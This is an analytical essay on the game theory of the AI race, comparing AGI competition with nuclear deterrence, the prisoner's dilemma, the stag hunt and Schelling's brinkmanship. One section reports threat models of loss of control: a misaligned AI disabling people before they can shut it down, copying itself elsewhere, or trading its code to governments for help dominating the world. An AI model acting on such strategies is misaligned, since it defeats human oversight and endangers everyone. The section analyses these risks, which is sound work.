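David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, thinks AGI would end deterrence. In *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he attributes the Cold War's stability to second-strike capability. He writes that in 1960 enough American submarines and hardened silos would have survived a Soviet surprise attack for the United States to retaliate. The date is a little early, since the first American missile submarine went on patrol only that November and the silos came later, but the bombers of 1960 posed a similar threat.

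Tan expects the winner of an AGI race to face no such retaliation, because its system could disable the loser's access to the loser's own military networks before the loser knew the race was over. Neither side can count on retaliating if it loses, so instead of settling into a stalemate, both hurry to deploy systems they know to be unsafe. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

The term comes from a mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). Two players can each deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first incurs a cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

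Invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose a player loses 10 points by deploying, a system has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100 points, and each player loses 1,000 points in a catastrophe. The first player can expect 80 points from the prize, minus 200 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deploying, for a total of −130. The second player wins nothing and bears the same risk, so its expected total is −200. Both players expect to lose, but going first is 70 points better than going second.

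If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the first player expects −1,930 and the second −2,000, so the gap is still 70. The catastrophe cancels out because it hits both players equally, whoever causes it. Tan's suicide region is the range of prizes for which a player loses by deploying but would lose more by coming second. In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. The worse catastrophe raises the upper limit to about 2,500, so players rush into a losing bet in more cases when the danger is greater.

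For comparison, Tan models the same decision for a nuclear first strike. If launching the strike has no downside of its own, his formula reduces to the scorpion calculation, including the 9% threshold. The prospect of a worse nuclear war does deter a first strike, because a country that attacks risks destruction it would avoid by waiting.

The algebra is right, but much depends on that last difference, which Tan assumes from the start. He compares going first only with going second, and leaves out the case where both players wait. Each then gets 0, with no prize and no catastrophe, which is far better than −130. Each would therefore wait for as long as it trusted the other to, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Tan anticipates this objection, saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which a player must expect its rival to press on. That may describe some moments well,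 but it is an assumption about what the players expect. A nuclear crisis in which each side felt sure that the other was about to launch would look just as bad, since waiting would no longer mean survival.

The model's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, the reason to go first disappears once the second player can expect about 44% of the gains. Tan puts the loser's share at roughly zero, relying on the claim in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first AGI would dominate every field. The model therefore assumes that AGI would destroy the second strike and works out the consequences, without testing that assumption.

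Tan's most useful result for understanding the companies concerns developers who trust themselves more than their rivals. If the first player thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, coming second is worth −300, and the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the worse it is, the more eager the player becomes to go first. The fear that keeps a scorpion still could therefore make such a developer speed up. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to somebody else.

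### Could AI remove the other side's sting?

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the fullest reply to the idea that the winner takes everything. He argues that if the loser can still retaliate, the winner is limited no matter how far ahead it is.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and the United States has thousands more warheads. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now its few weapons make it quite secure from invasion. Fearon expects the same of a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI. The winner might become enormously rich, but its extra wealth, like Oppenheimer's twenty-thousandth bomb, would not let it invade the loser.

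To escape this limit, the winner would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a country has spread its weapons over 100 sites and an attacker's first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time. If a single surviving weapon is punishment enough, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% at every site to get the risk of retaliation below 9%.

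The defender can also keep making the attacker's task harder. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Since nobody can rehearse such an attack, a leader would also have to trust a superintelligent adviser's estimate of the odds.

A cyberattack on the command system is more worrying because the chances of disabling each weapon are not independent, and one success might disable them all. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the victim regained control.

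Countries can respond to defences by changing how they deliver their weapons. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Missiles that change course unpredictably would also make defence harder.

Tan could reply that a superintelligence would find a way around all of this. Fearon's answer to such arguments is that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is nothing useful to say about policy, and there is no case for racing either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Fearon's argument is stronger for any AI that people can describe in some detail. Tan's argument depends on a clean and total victory over a nuclear-armed state, and he doesn't explain in his essay or his model how the winner would achieve it.

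But Fearon's case has limits. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike until the other side adapted, and that adapting could itself be dangerous. Bombs hidden in an enemy's cities or missiles that nobody can recall after launch would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental war more likely. And nuclear weapons protect only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war for, so the loser of an AI race might keep its capital and still lose disputed territory.

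### What each side believes

Deterrence also depends on how likely leaders think retaliation is. If the true chance of retaliation is 60% but a leader believes it is 5%, the leader has a reason to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that an unfounded fear of being disarmed could also lead a government to attack. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

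The country that is falling behind may be the more dangerous one. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that no government can be confident of winning, and that one which thought it was losing might turn to extreme measures, such as a nuclear explosion high above the sea off the enemy's coast. The explosion would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the enemy would only respond in kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that a milder threat, sabotage of the leader's AI projects, could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In both cases the losing side can strike before the race is over, whereas in Tan's essay it is helpless at the end.

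Few people who borrow from the Cold War seem to remember that Oppenheimer also argued for candour. He thought it very dangerous for the enemy not to know the basic facts. Sarah Kreps makes a similar case about AI. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has, and that faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects that speed makes developers cut corners. They could both be right, since it is possible to want more openness without wanting faster progress.

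Candour is harder with AI than with bombs. Oppenheimer could separate the number and effects of weapons, which he wanted to publish, from the secrets he thought the government should keep. An AI company can publish what its system can do without publishing how it built it, but learning that something is possible may be enough to start a rival working on it. Tan adds that reliable information that a rival is years away from AGI would let the leader slow down and work on safety, but information that the leader is weeks away might panic the country behind into releasing an unsafe system of its own. Oppenheimer did not have to worry about this, because a country that was behind in nuclear weapons could not catch up by exploding an unfinished bomb.

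### The third party in the bottle

Unlike a hydrogen bomb, a superintelligence might have aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race: losing to a rival, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. They regard the first two as familiar from earlier arms races and the third as new, and they argue that any analysis that omits loss of control is drastically incomplete. Fearon's analysis is incomplete by that standard, as he more or less admits when he writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act as agents in their own right.

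Fear of retaliation would do little to restrain people or a misaligned AI. People could prevent retaliation by switching the system off in time, and the AI could prevent it by disabling them first. With retaliation so unlikely, whichever side can strike first has good reason to, as in the scorpion example when *p* is close to zero. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to try to shut it down, and both may have an incentive to strike first even if they would prefer to cooperate.

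They think people could win such a contest only before the system became superintelligent. After that, it could copy itself elsewhere and would not have to stay in the bottle with everyone else.

None of this is certain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but most did not.

An AI in this position could also exploit the rivalry between governments. Rendall and colleagues repeat the philosopher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might well accept.

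The rivalry also makes it more likely that someone will build such a system carelessly. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that losing to a rival is the worst possible outcome may accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of the system. Fearon's argument bears on this risk, though he does not pursue the point. If a country with nuclear weapons can survive losing the AI race, its leaders have much less reason to take that risk. Convincing both governments that their deterrents are safe might therefore help AI safety as well as peace.

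A government that fears a disarming strike could protect its deterrent by handing the decision to retaliate to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but it would also put an AI system in charge of the weapons that Fearon relies on to restrain whoever wins the race.

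## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Oppenheimer's scorpions choose whether to sting, but AI developers must first choose whether to keep building. People who think developers cannot stop often call this choice a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the label is right, even a developer who fully understands the danger will race, and warnings alone will not change anything.

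### From RAND to the arms race

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. They wanted to test an idea of John Nash, who had just proposed that the solution to a game is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Flood and Dresher's game had a single equilibrium, and both players did badly in it. Two of their colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, played it 100 times in a row for pennies. In theory both should have defected every time, but they both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds. Nash objected that 100 rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, which made the experiment a poor test of his theory.

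Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash's doctorate at Princeton, added the prisoners that spring, when he had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The police hold two men separately and charge them with a joint crime. If only one confesses, he gets a small reward and the other pays a fine twice as large. If both confess, each pays a smaller fine, and if neither does, both go free. Whatever the other does, each man does better by confessing, so both confess and are fined. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter, leaves out the fines and has a prisoner betray his partner in the hope of going free.

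In a nuclear version of the prisoner's dilemma, each superpower is safer with the bomb whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had paid for one. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport made the comparison in the 1960s, and Jervis used the game in his 1978 article on the security dilemma, alongside the stag hunt.

The prisoner's dilemma describes building nuclear weapons but not firing them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, gives an example of each. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country that arms alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while if both arm, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that faces retaliation, like a scorpion in a bottle, has a reason to strike only if it expects the other side to strike anyway. Firing is therefore a stag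 hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will.

### One model, four games

Which of these games does the AI race resemble? A small model with invented numbers helps here. Two developers each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 60. Otherwise one of them eventually wins, which is worth 100 to the winner and 10 to the loser, unless there is a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. The chance of catastrophe is *q* if one developer races and *p* if both do. In a mutual race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected payoffs are then:

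- Both pause: 60 each.
- One races: 100 × (1 − *q*) for the racer and 10 × (1 − *q*) for the one that paused.
- Both race: 55 × (1 − *p*) each, since 55 is halfway between winning and losing.

The table shows what happens under four sets of beliefs about the risk.

| *q* | *p* | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 60 | 90 | 9 | 44 | Prisoner's dilemma |
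| 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 22 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 60 | 90 | 9 | 5.5 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 2.75 | Pausing is always better |

With the low risks in the top row, a developer gets 90 by racing and 60 by pausing if its rival pauses. If the rival races, the developer gets 44 by racing and 9 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 44 each, though each would get 60 if both paused.

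When *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, a developer whose rival pauses gets a payoff of 60 by pausing and 50 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 5 by pausing and 22 by racing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The game becomes Chicken when one racer is fairly unlikely to cause a disaster but two almost certainly would. Each developer would most like to race alone, for a payoff of 90, but if the other is already racing, it gets more by giving way (9) than by joining in (5.5). When the chance of disaster is 0.5 with one racer (*q*) and 0.95 with two (*p*), pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs a treaty or trust in the other to pause.

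The payoffs for winning, losing and pausing are the same in every row, and only the beliefs about risk change. With these payoffs, a developer no longer gains by breaking a mutual pause once *q* is above 40%. It would pause while its rival races only if a second racer cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than a fifth of what it is with one racer. So the realistic disagreement is mostly over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

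The value of a pause matters too. Someone who thinks a pause would cause many deaths, by delaying cures that AI would find, might value a mutual pause at 50. If *p* is below about 9%, both developers then prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so there is no dilemma.

The two developers may hold different beliefs, and one confident developer is enough to start the race. Suppose that one, the optimist, has the beliefs in the top row and the other, the pessimist, has those of the stag hunt. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and races too, because it gets 22 by racing and only 5 by pausing alone, even though it would have kept to a mutual pause.

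A mistake about what the rival wants has the same effect. The psychologist Scott Plous surveyed US senators in the 1980s and found that they preferred mutual disarmament to an American advantage, but believed that Soviet leaders would most like to stay armed while the United States disarmed. If Soviet leaders had the same preferences and the same belief about the Americans, each side was playing a stag hunt and thought its opponent was playing a prisoner's dilemma.

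### Why two racers may be more dangerous than one

In the table, *p* is always higher than *q*. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason for this in "Racing to the precipice", a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2016. "Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) restates and extends their model.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

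Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under *s* − *g*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *g* to that team, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most *g* / *e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *g* / *e*, or full safety if its lead is large enough.

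With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, the leader chooses 30% safety, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 60% safety. At that same enmity, a lead of 0.5 removes the risk completely. These figures illustrate Aschenbrenner's point about comfortable leads.

More teams can raise the risk of disaster, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are distributed evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its highest, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

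If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Surprisingly, full knowledge of both capabilities raises the chance to 67%. Teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Without that knowledge, they cannot be sure that a cut would gain them anything.

Emery and colleagues show that this result, which would count against Oppenheimer's policy of candour, depends on an extreme assumption. In the original model, the team with even the slightest lead in performance is certain to win. They add luck, so that a team slightly behind can still come first. As luck matters more, publishing everyone's capabilities becomes safer than having each team know only its own. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra recklessness of teams that learn they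 are close. Real AI research involves plenty of luck, so the case against openness looks weak for the race so far. It would be stronger in a final sprint in which a few days' lead decided the outcome.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the losers' systems contribute to the danger, the riskier the race becomes. Losers cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

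### What the players stand to win and lose

The strongest arguments for calling AI a prisoner's dilemma rest on how much the loser would suffer. Aschenbrenner thought a country months behind might never catch up, which would make any arms control agreement "extremely unstable". The writer Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that mutual assured destruction cannot work for superintelligence, because building it and using it as a weapon are the same act. A country that stopped building would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that an agreement could hold only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

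*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers Ash with a model much like the one above. A mutual pause is worth 0, winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*. Racing alone is worse than a mutual pause once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly as Ash supposed. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the race could be a stag hunt.

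The size of the loss from coming second does not appear in the formula. However terrible it is to lose, a developer that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to race for a prize that isn't worth the risk. This is a good reply to Ash, but a worse loss does raise the amount of trust a developer needs before it should pause. In the stag hunt from the table, a developer should pause if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −100 instead of 10, the game is still a stag hunt, but the developer has to be at least 83% sure.

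The estimate of *D* is also debatable. A reader of the post pointed out that someone who controlled a superintelligence might expect to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. For that person, catastrophe may be far less than nine times as bad as winning is good. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two beliefs motivating an American race also make racing far too dangerous. These beliefs are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman make this argument without estimating the risk of losing control.

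They see three obstacles to winning the race. First, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed that it could still win. Second, a system that developed fast enough to outclass a superpower's armed forces would be especially hard to control. Third, anyone who did control it would have too much power at home for democracy to survive.

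In the worked model, war and loss of control both raise *q*, while the threat to democracy lowers the value of winning. If winning is worth less than 60, neither side is tempted to break a mutual pause, even when the risk is zero. Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

The argument works well against anyone who holds both beliefs. Katzke and Futerman accept that it does not apply to a government that wants a lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons. It also does not apply to officials who think a rival is too ill-informed or too timid to attack. The point about democracy assumes that the decision-makers would mind losing it, and a president who expected to be in charge of the system might not.

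RAND returned to the prisoner's dilemma with *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite the title, the result is similar to the one in the table, in that the outcome depends on what the players believe.

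The model makes two important assumptions. The first is that one country is certain to develop AGI, so the countries can choose how carefully to proceed but not whether to stop. The second is that both countries have the same beliefs about the benefits and risks, which excludes cases where an optimistic country draws a pessimistic one into a race. Abraham and colleagues describe countries stuck in a position that neither can leave on its own without losing, though both would gain by leaving together. This is equally true of two countries racing in a stag hunt, where each gets 22 but would get 5 by changing course alone and 60 if both changed course. Being stuck in a race therefore does not prove that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

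In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, proposed a different image to replace the arms race. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, he would at least sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to start.

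Grace's picture includes two things that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. The sprinter endangers himself as much as everyone else, and there is enough on the far shore for those who walk. The picture is less convincing if whoever arrives first can keep it all. In Tan's "suicide region", self-confidence makes developers hurry in a race that has already begun. Grace's sprinter shows that self-confidence can also start a race, even in a stag hunt. A developer that puts the risk at 50% for a rival but only 30% for itself expects a payoff of 70 from racing alone, more than the 60 it would get from a mutual pause.

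### Playing more than once

Alchian and Williams cooperated partly because each could punish the other in the next round. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, Rapoport's Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move, so it too punished a defection in the next round.

Suppose a developer that cheats on the pause gets 90 once, and both developers then race forever for 44 a round. With the payoffs in the top row of the table, keeping to the pause is better if the chance of another round is above about 65%.

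But this only makes sense if each round settles a small part of the race. If one burst of secret work could produce a superintelligence that dominates everyone, the victim would have no next round to retaliate in. Cooperation is also harder to sustain when the players know which round is the last. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in that round, and players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the round before. Two governments that both expected AGI in a particular year might keep an agreement for a while and then break it when it was most needed.

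A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

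In a stag hunt, verification may be enough by itself to sustain an agreement, because a developer that can see its rival has paused wants to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer is tempted to race even when it is certain its rival has paused, so verification has to catch cheating early enough for the other side to catch up or impose a penalty. Believing the risk is higher therefore makes an agreement easier to keep as well as more worthwhile. Whether inspectors could detect a hidden AI project is a separate question.

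### Should one developer stop alone?

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reopened this question with "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It is his name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop even if their rivals don't, and that worried employees must resign. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition and sets out the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail. He also wants to be ready for everything else, which he calls Plan C.

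Under Plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment, meaning making AI pursue the aims people intend, build up a lead. They then pause among themselves at the dangerous point and use the lead to work on safety. If they stop now, they will have no lead to use. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees that the trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post.) Alexander's worry is an old one. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists his earlier reasons for disliking a slowdown, with losing an arms race first.

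The worked model partly supports Alexander. Against a rival that is certain to race, pausing alone yields a payoff of 9 instead of 44 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 instead of 22 in the stag hunt. But this comparison treats the rival's choice as fixed and stopping as permanent.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, drops both assumptions. In a trial pause, a company would announce that it had stopped research on more capable systems, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Suppose a developer loses ground in a failed trial, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, its expected payoff is about 37 if it has to resume, 44 if it never pauses, and 60 if the rival joins and both keep to the pause. A trial pause is then worthwhile if the rival has at least a 31% chance of joining, compared with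 about 69% for a permanent pause. With the more pessimistic beliefs of the stag hunt, the threshold for a trial pause is only 9%.

A conditional pause has a nuclear precedent. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and a treaty banning such tests followed within two months. Kennedy could rely on instruments to detect a Soviet explosion, but a company that paused would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused too. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such evidence, so he doubts that a conditional pause is easier to get than an unconditional one.

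Plan C also depends on the careful company making the race safer by taking part. Suppose a reckless rival racing alone would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careful company's own system would have a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the careful company's presence lowers the average risk to 30%. But its presence also pressures both companies to hurry. If that adds more than 10 percentage points to the average risk, everyone would be safer if the careful company left. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company is badly placed to judge them because it profits from staying in the race.

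In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a moral version of this complaint by asking what happens if everyone adopts the same rule. He thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, though it sounds wiser, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to reach dangerous AI first. Their rivals can consider themselves the good side too. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also worries Plan C would breed mistrust among the safety-minded companies themselves. That would be a serious flaw, since the plan needs those companies to pause together just when each has most to gain by continuing.

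In his reply to Buterin, Alexander wrote that he would like every country to sign a nuclear disarmament treaty, but that he doesn't think any country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also compared stopping alone in the AI race to Ukraine surrendering, and acknowledged that none of his analogies was perfect.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers a different nuclear story. In a world where firing more than 100 weapons would cause human extinction, Badistan is secretly building enough to threaten everyone and seize power. Thirdistan finds out and starts building its own stockpile, planning to seize power first and then disarm Badistan. You govern Goodistan, which already has all the weapons it wants, and you stop Badistan. Pace asks whether you should now reward Thirdistan or punish it as well.

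Pace is right that disarmament is a poor match for stopping AI research. A country that gives up its arsenal loses protection, whereas a company that stops training new models keeps the ones it has, and an unfinished superintelligence deters nobody. Stopping is closer to calling off a bomb test that might kill everyone. Emery and colleagues recall that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

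But Alexander has a reply, which is that Pace's story changes who is making the decision. Goodistan is strong enough to stop both others, whereas Alexander's analogies are about a party that cannot stop its enemies and can only choose whether to stay in the contest. The American companies are more like Badistan and Thirdistan, because the US government could order them all to stop at once. Each company's reluctance to stop alone is then a reason for the government to act. No authority can give such an order to both the United States and China, so the comparison with disarmament fits governments better than it fits the companies and employees Alexander was mostly defending.

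## Does Schelling's theory of brinkmanship explain risk-taking in the AI race?

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma accepts danger in order to keep up. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who create danger to frighten a rival into giving way. If AI developers are doing this, their recklessness is a bargaining tactic, and it should stop once somebody concedes. Otherwise, his theory will suggest the wrong remedies.

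### Threats that nobody believes

Some threats are easy to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had stayed up recalculating whether this was the right policy. A threat to start a nuclear war over a distant city is much harder to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the country that made it.

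Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described the general problem in a 1959 lecture. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) sets out a game in which a victim can comply or resist and the threatener can punish or accept. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. But the threatener only has to make punishment plausible enough, because even a small chance of a terrible loss can deter, as it does with the scorpions.

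In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that if the punishment is suicidal and the threatener is sane, even a small chance of it has to come from something the threatener does not fully control. Suppose a man in a boat says he will tip it over and drown everyone unless his companion rows. The companion will not believe him. But if the man starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even though neither of them wants it to, so the companion has a good reason to row. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

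To raise the risk of war, a government has to do something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops into a disputed area. As Schelling pointed out, it cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. He pictured the American forces in Europe as a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily odds of an explosion rising as Soviet troops advanced. People usually described those forces as a trip wire that would certainly set off a general war if Soviet troops crossed it. In Schelling's version, even a limited war that the West expected to lose could deter an attack, because it might turn into a much larger one.

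The risk also has to be moderate. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car might crash before the hitchhiker obeys, so the driver has to pick a speed whose risk he can bear for a while. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

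### Two people on a slope

Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. The slope is irregular, so neither the people on it nor anyone watching can tell how much more dangerous the next step will be. Someone who is roped to an enemy and moves down it may slip despite every effort to hold on, dragging the enemy down too. Schelling thought that most people wrongly pictured the brink as a sharp edge where a person can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump, which would leave someone roped to an enemy with only the threat of suicide.

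In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling makes the two people mountaineers. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott, who build a 2022 article around the image, describe a climber stepping closer to the edge, standing on one foot or even dancing on loose gravel. These moves only require the climber to be willing to bear more risk than the other can tolerate, not to be willing to die.

A small calculation shows who should give way. Suppose that pressing on wins 100 unless there is a disaster, which costs 900. If the chance of disaster is *r*, pressing on is worth

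100 × (1 − *r*) − 900 × *r* = 100 − 1,000*r*.

One side gets 40 by backing down, so it presses on while the risk is below 6%. Its rival cares less about the dispute and gets 70 by backing down, so it yields once the risk reaches 3%. At a risk of 4%, pressing on is worth 60 to either side, so the more determined side presses on and its rival backs down.

The calculation assumes that both sides see the same risk. If the rival thinks the danger is half what it really is, it will hold out until the true risk reaches 6%, just as long as its more determined opponent. If it underestimates the danger still further, it will win, so a side can win at brinkmanship through complacency as well as resolve.

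### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy demanded their removal and imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The blockade could not remove missiles already on the island, but it created a chance that warships would start shooting.

Events then raised the risk of war further. As Pauly and McDermott recount, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, another was shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. On the usual reading, he was less willing than Kennedy to bear the risk.

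Kennedy had made a clear demand, both governments could see the danger, and Khrushchev could end the danger by meeting the demand. But the risk put pressure on Kennedy too. He promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the outcome was partly a trade. The United States also had many more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces nearby. Khrushchev's retreat fits Schelling's theory, but it does not prove that tolerance for risk decided the crisis.

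### Most AI developers are not making a threat

A company that shortens its safety tests usually wants to release its system sooner and demands nothing from its rivals. For most developers, the added risk is an unwanted by-product of haste, and they would accept the same speed without it. A brinkman would refuse that offer, because the danger gives him power over his opponent. These developers also have commercial reasons to play down the risk, whereas a brinkman wants his opponent to notice it.

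Some plans for the race do contain a demand. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, Washington would use its lead to make Beijing accept American terms. But the pressure would come from American superiority, not from a danger that threatens both countries equally.

Developers also disagree about how large the risk is. Someone else's carelessness will not frighten a rival that considers a catastrophe nearly impossible. If fear does make a developer drop out, it will be the one that takes the danger most seriously.

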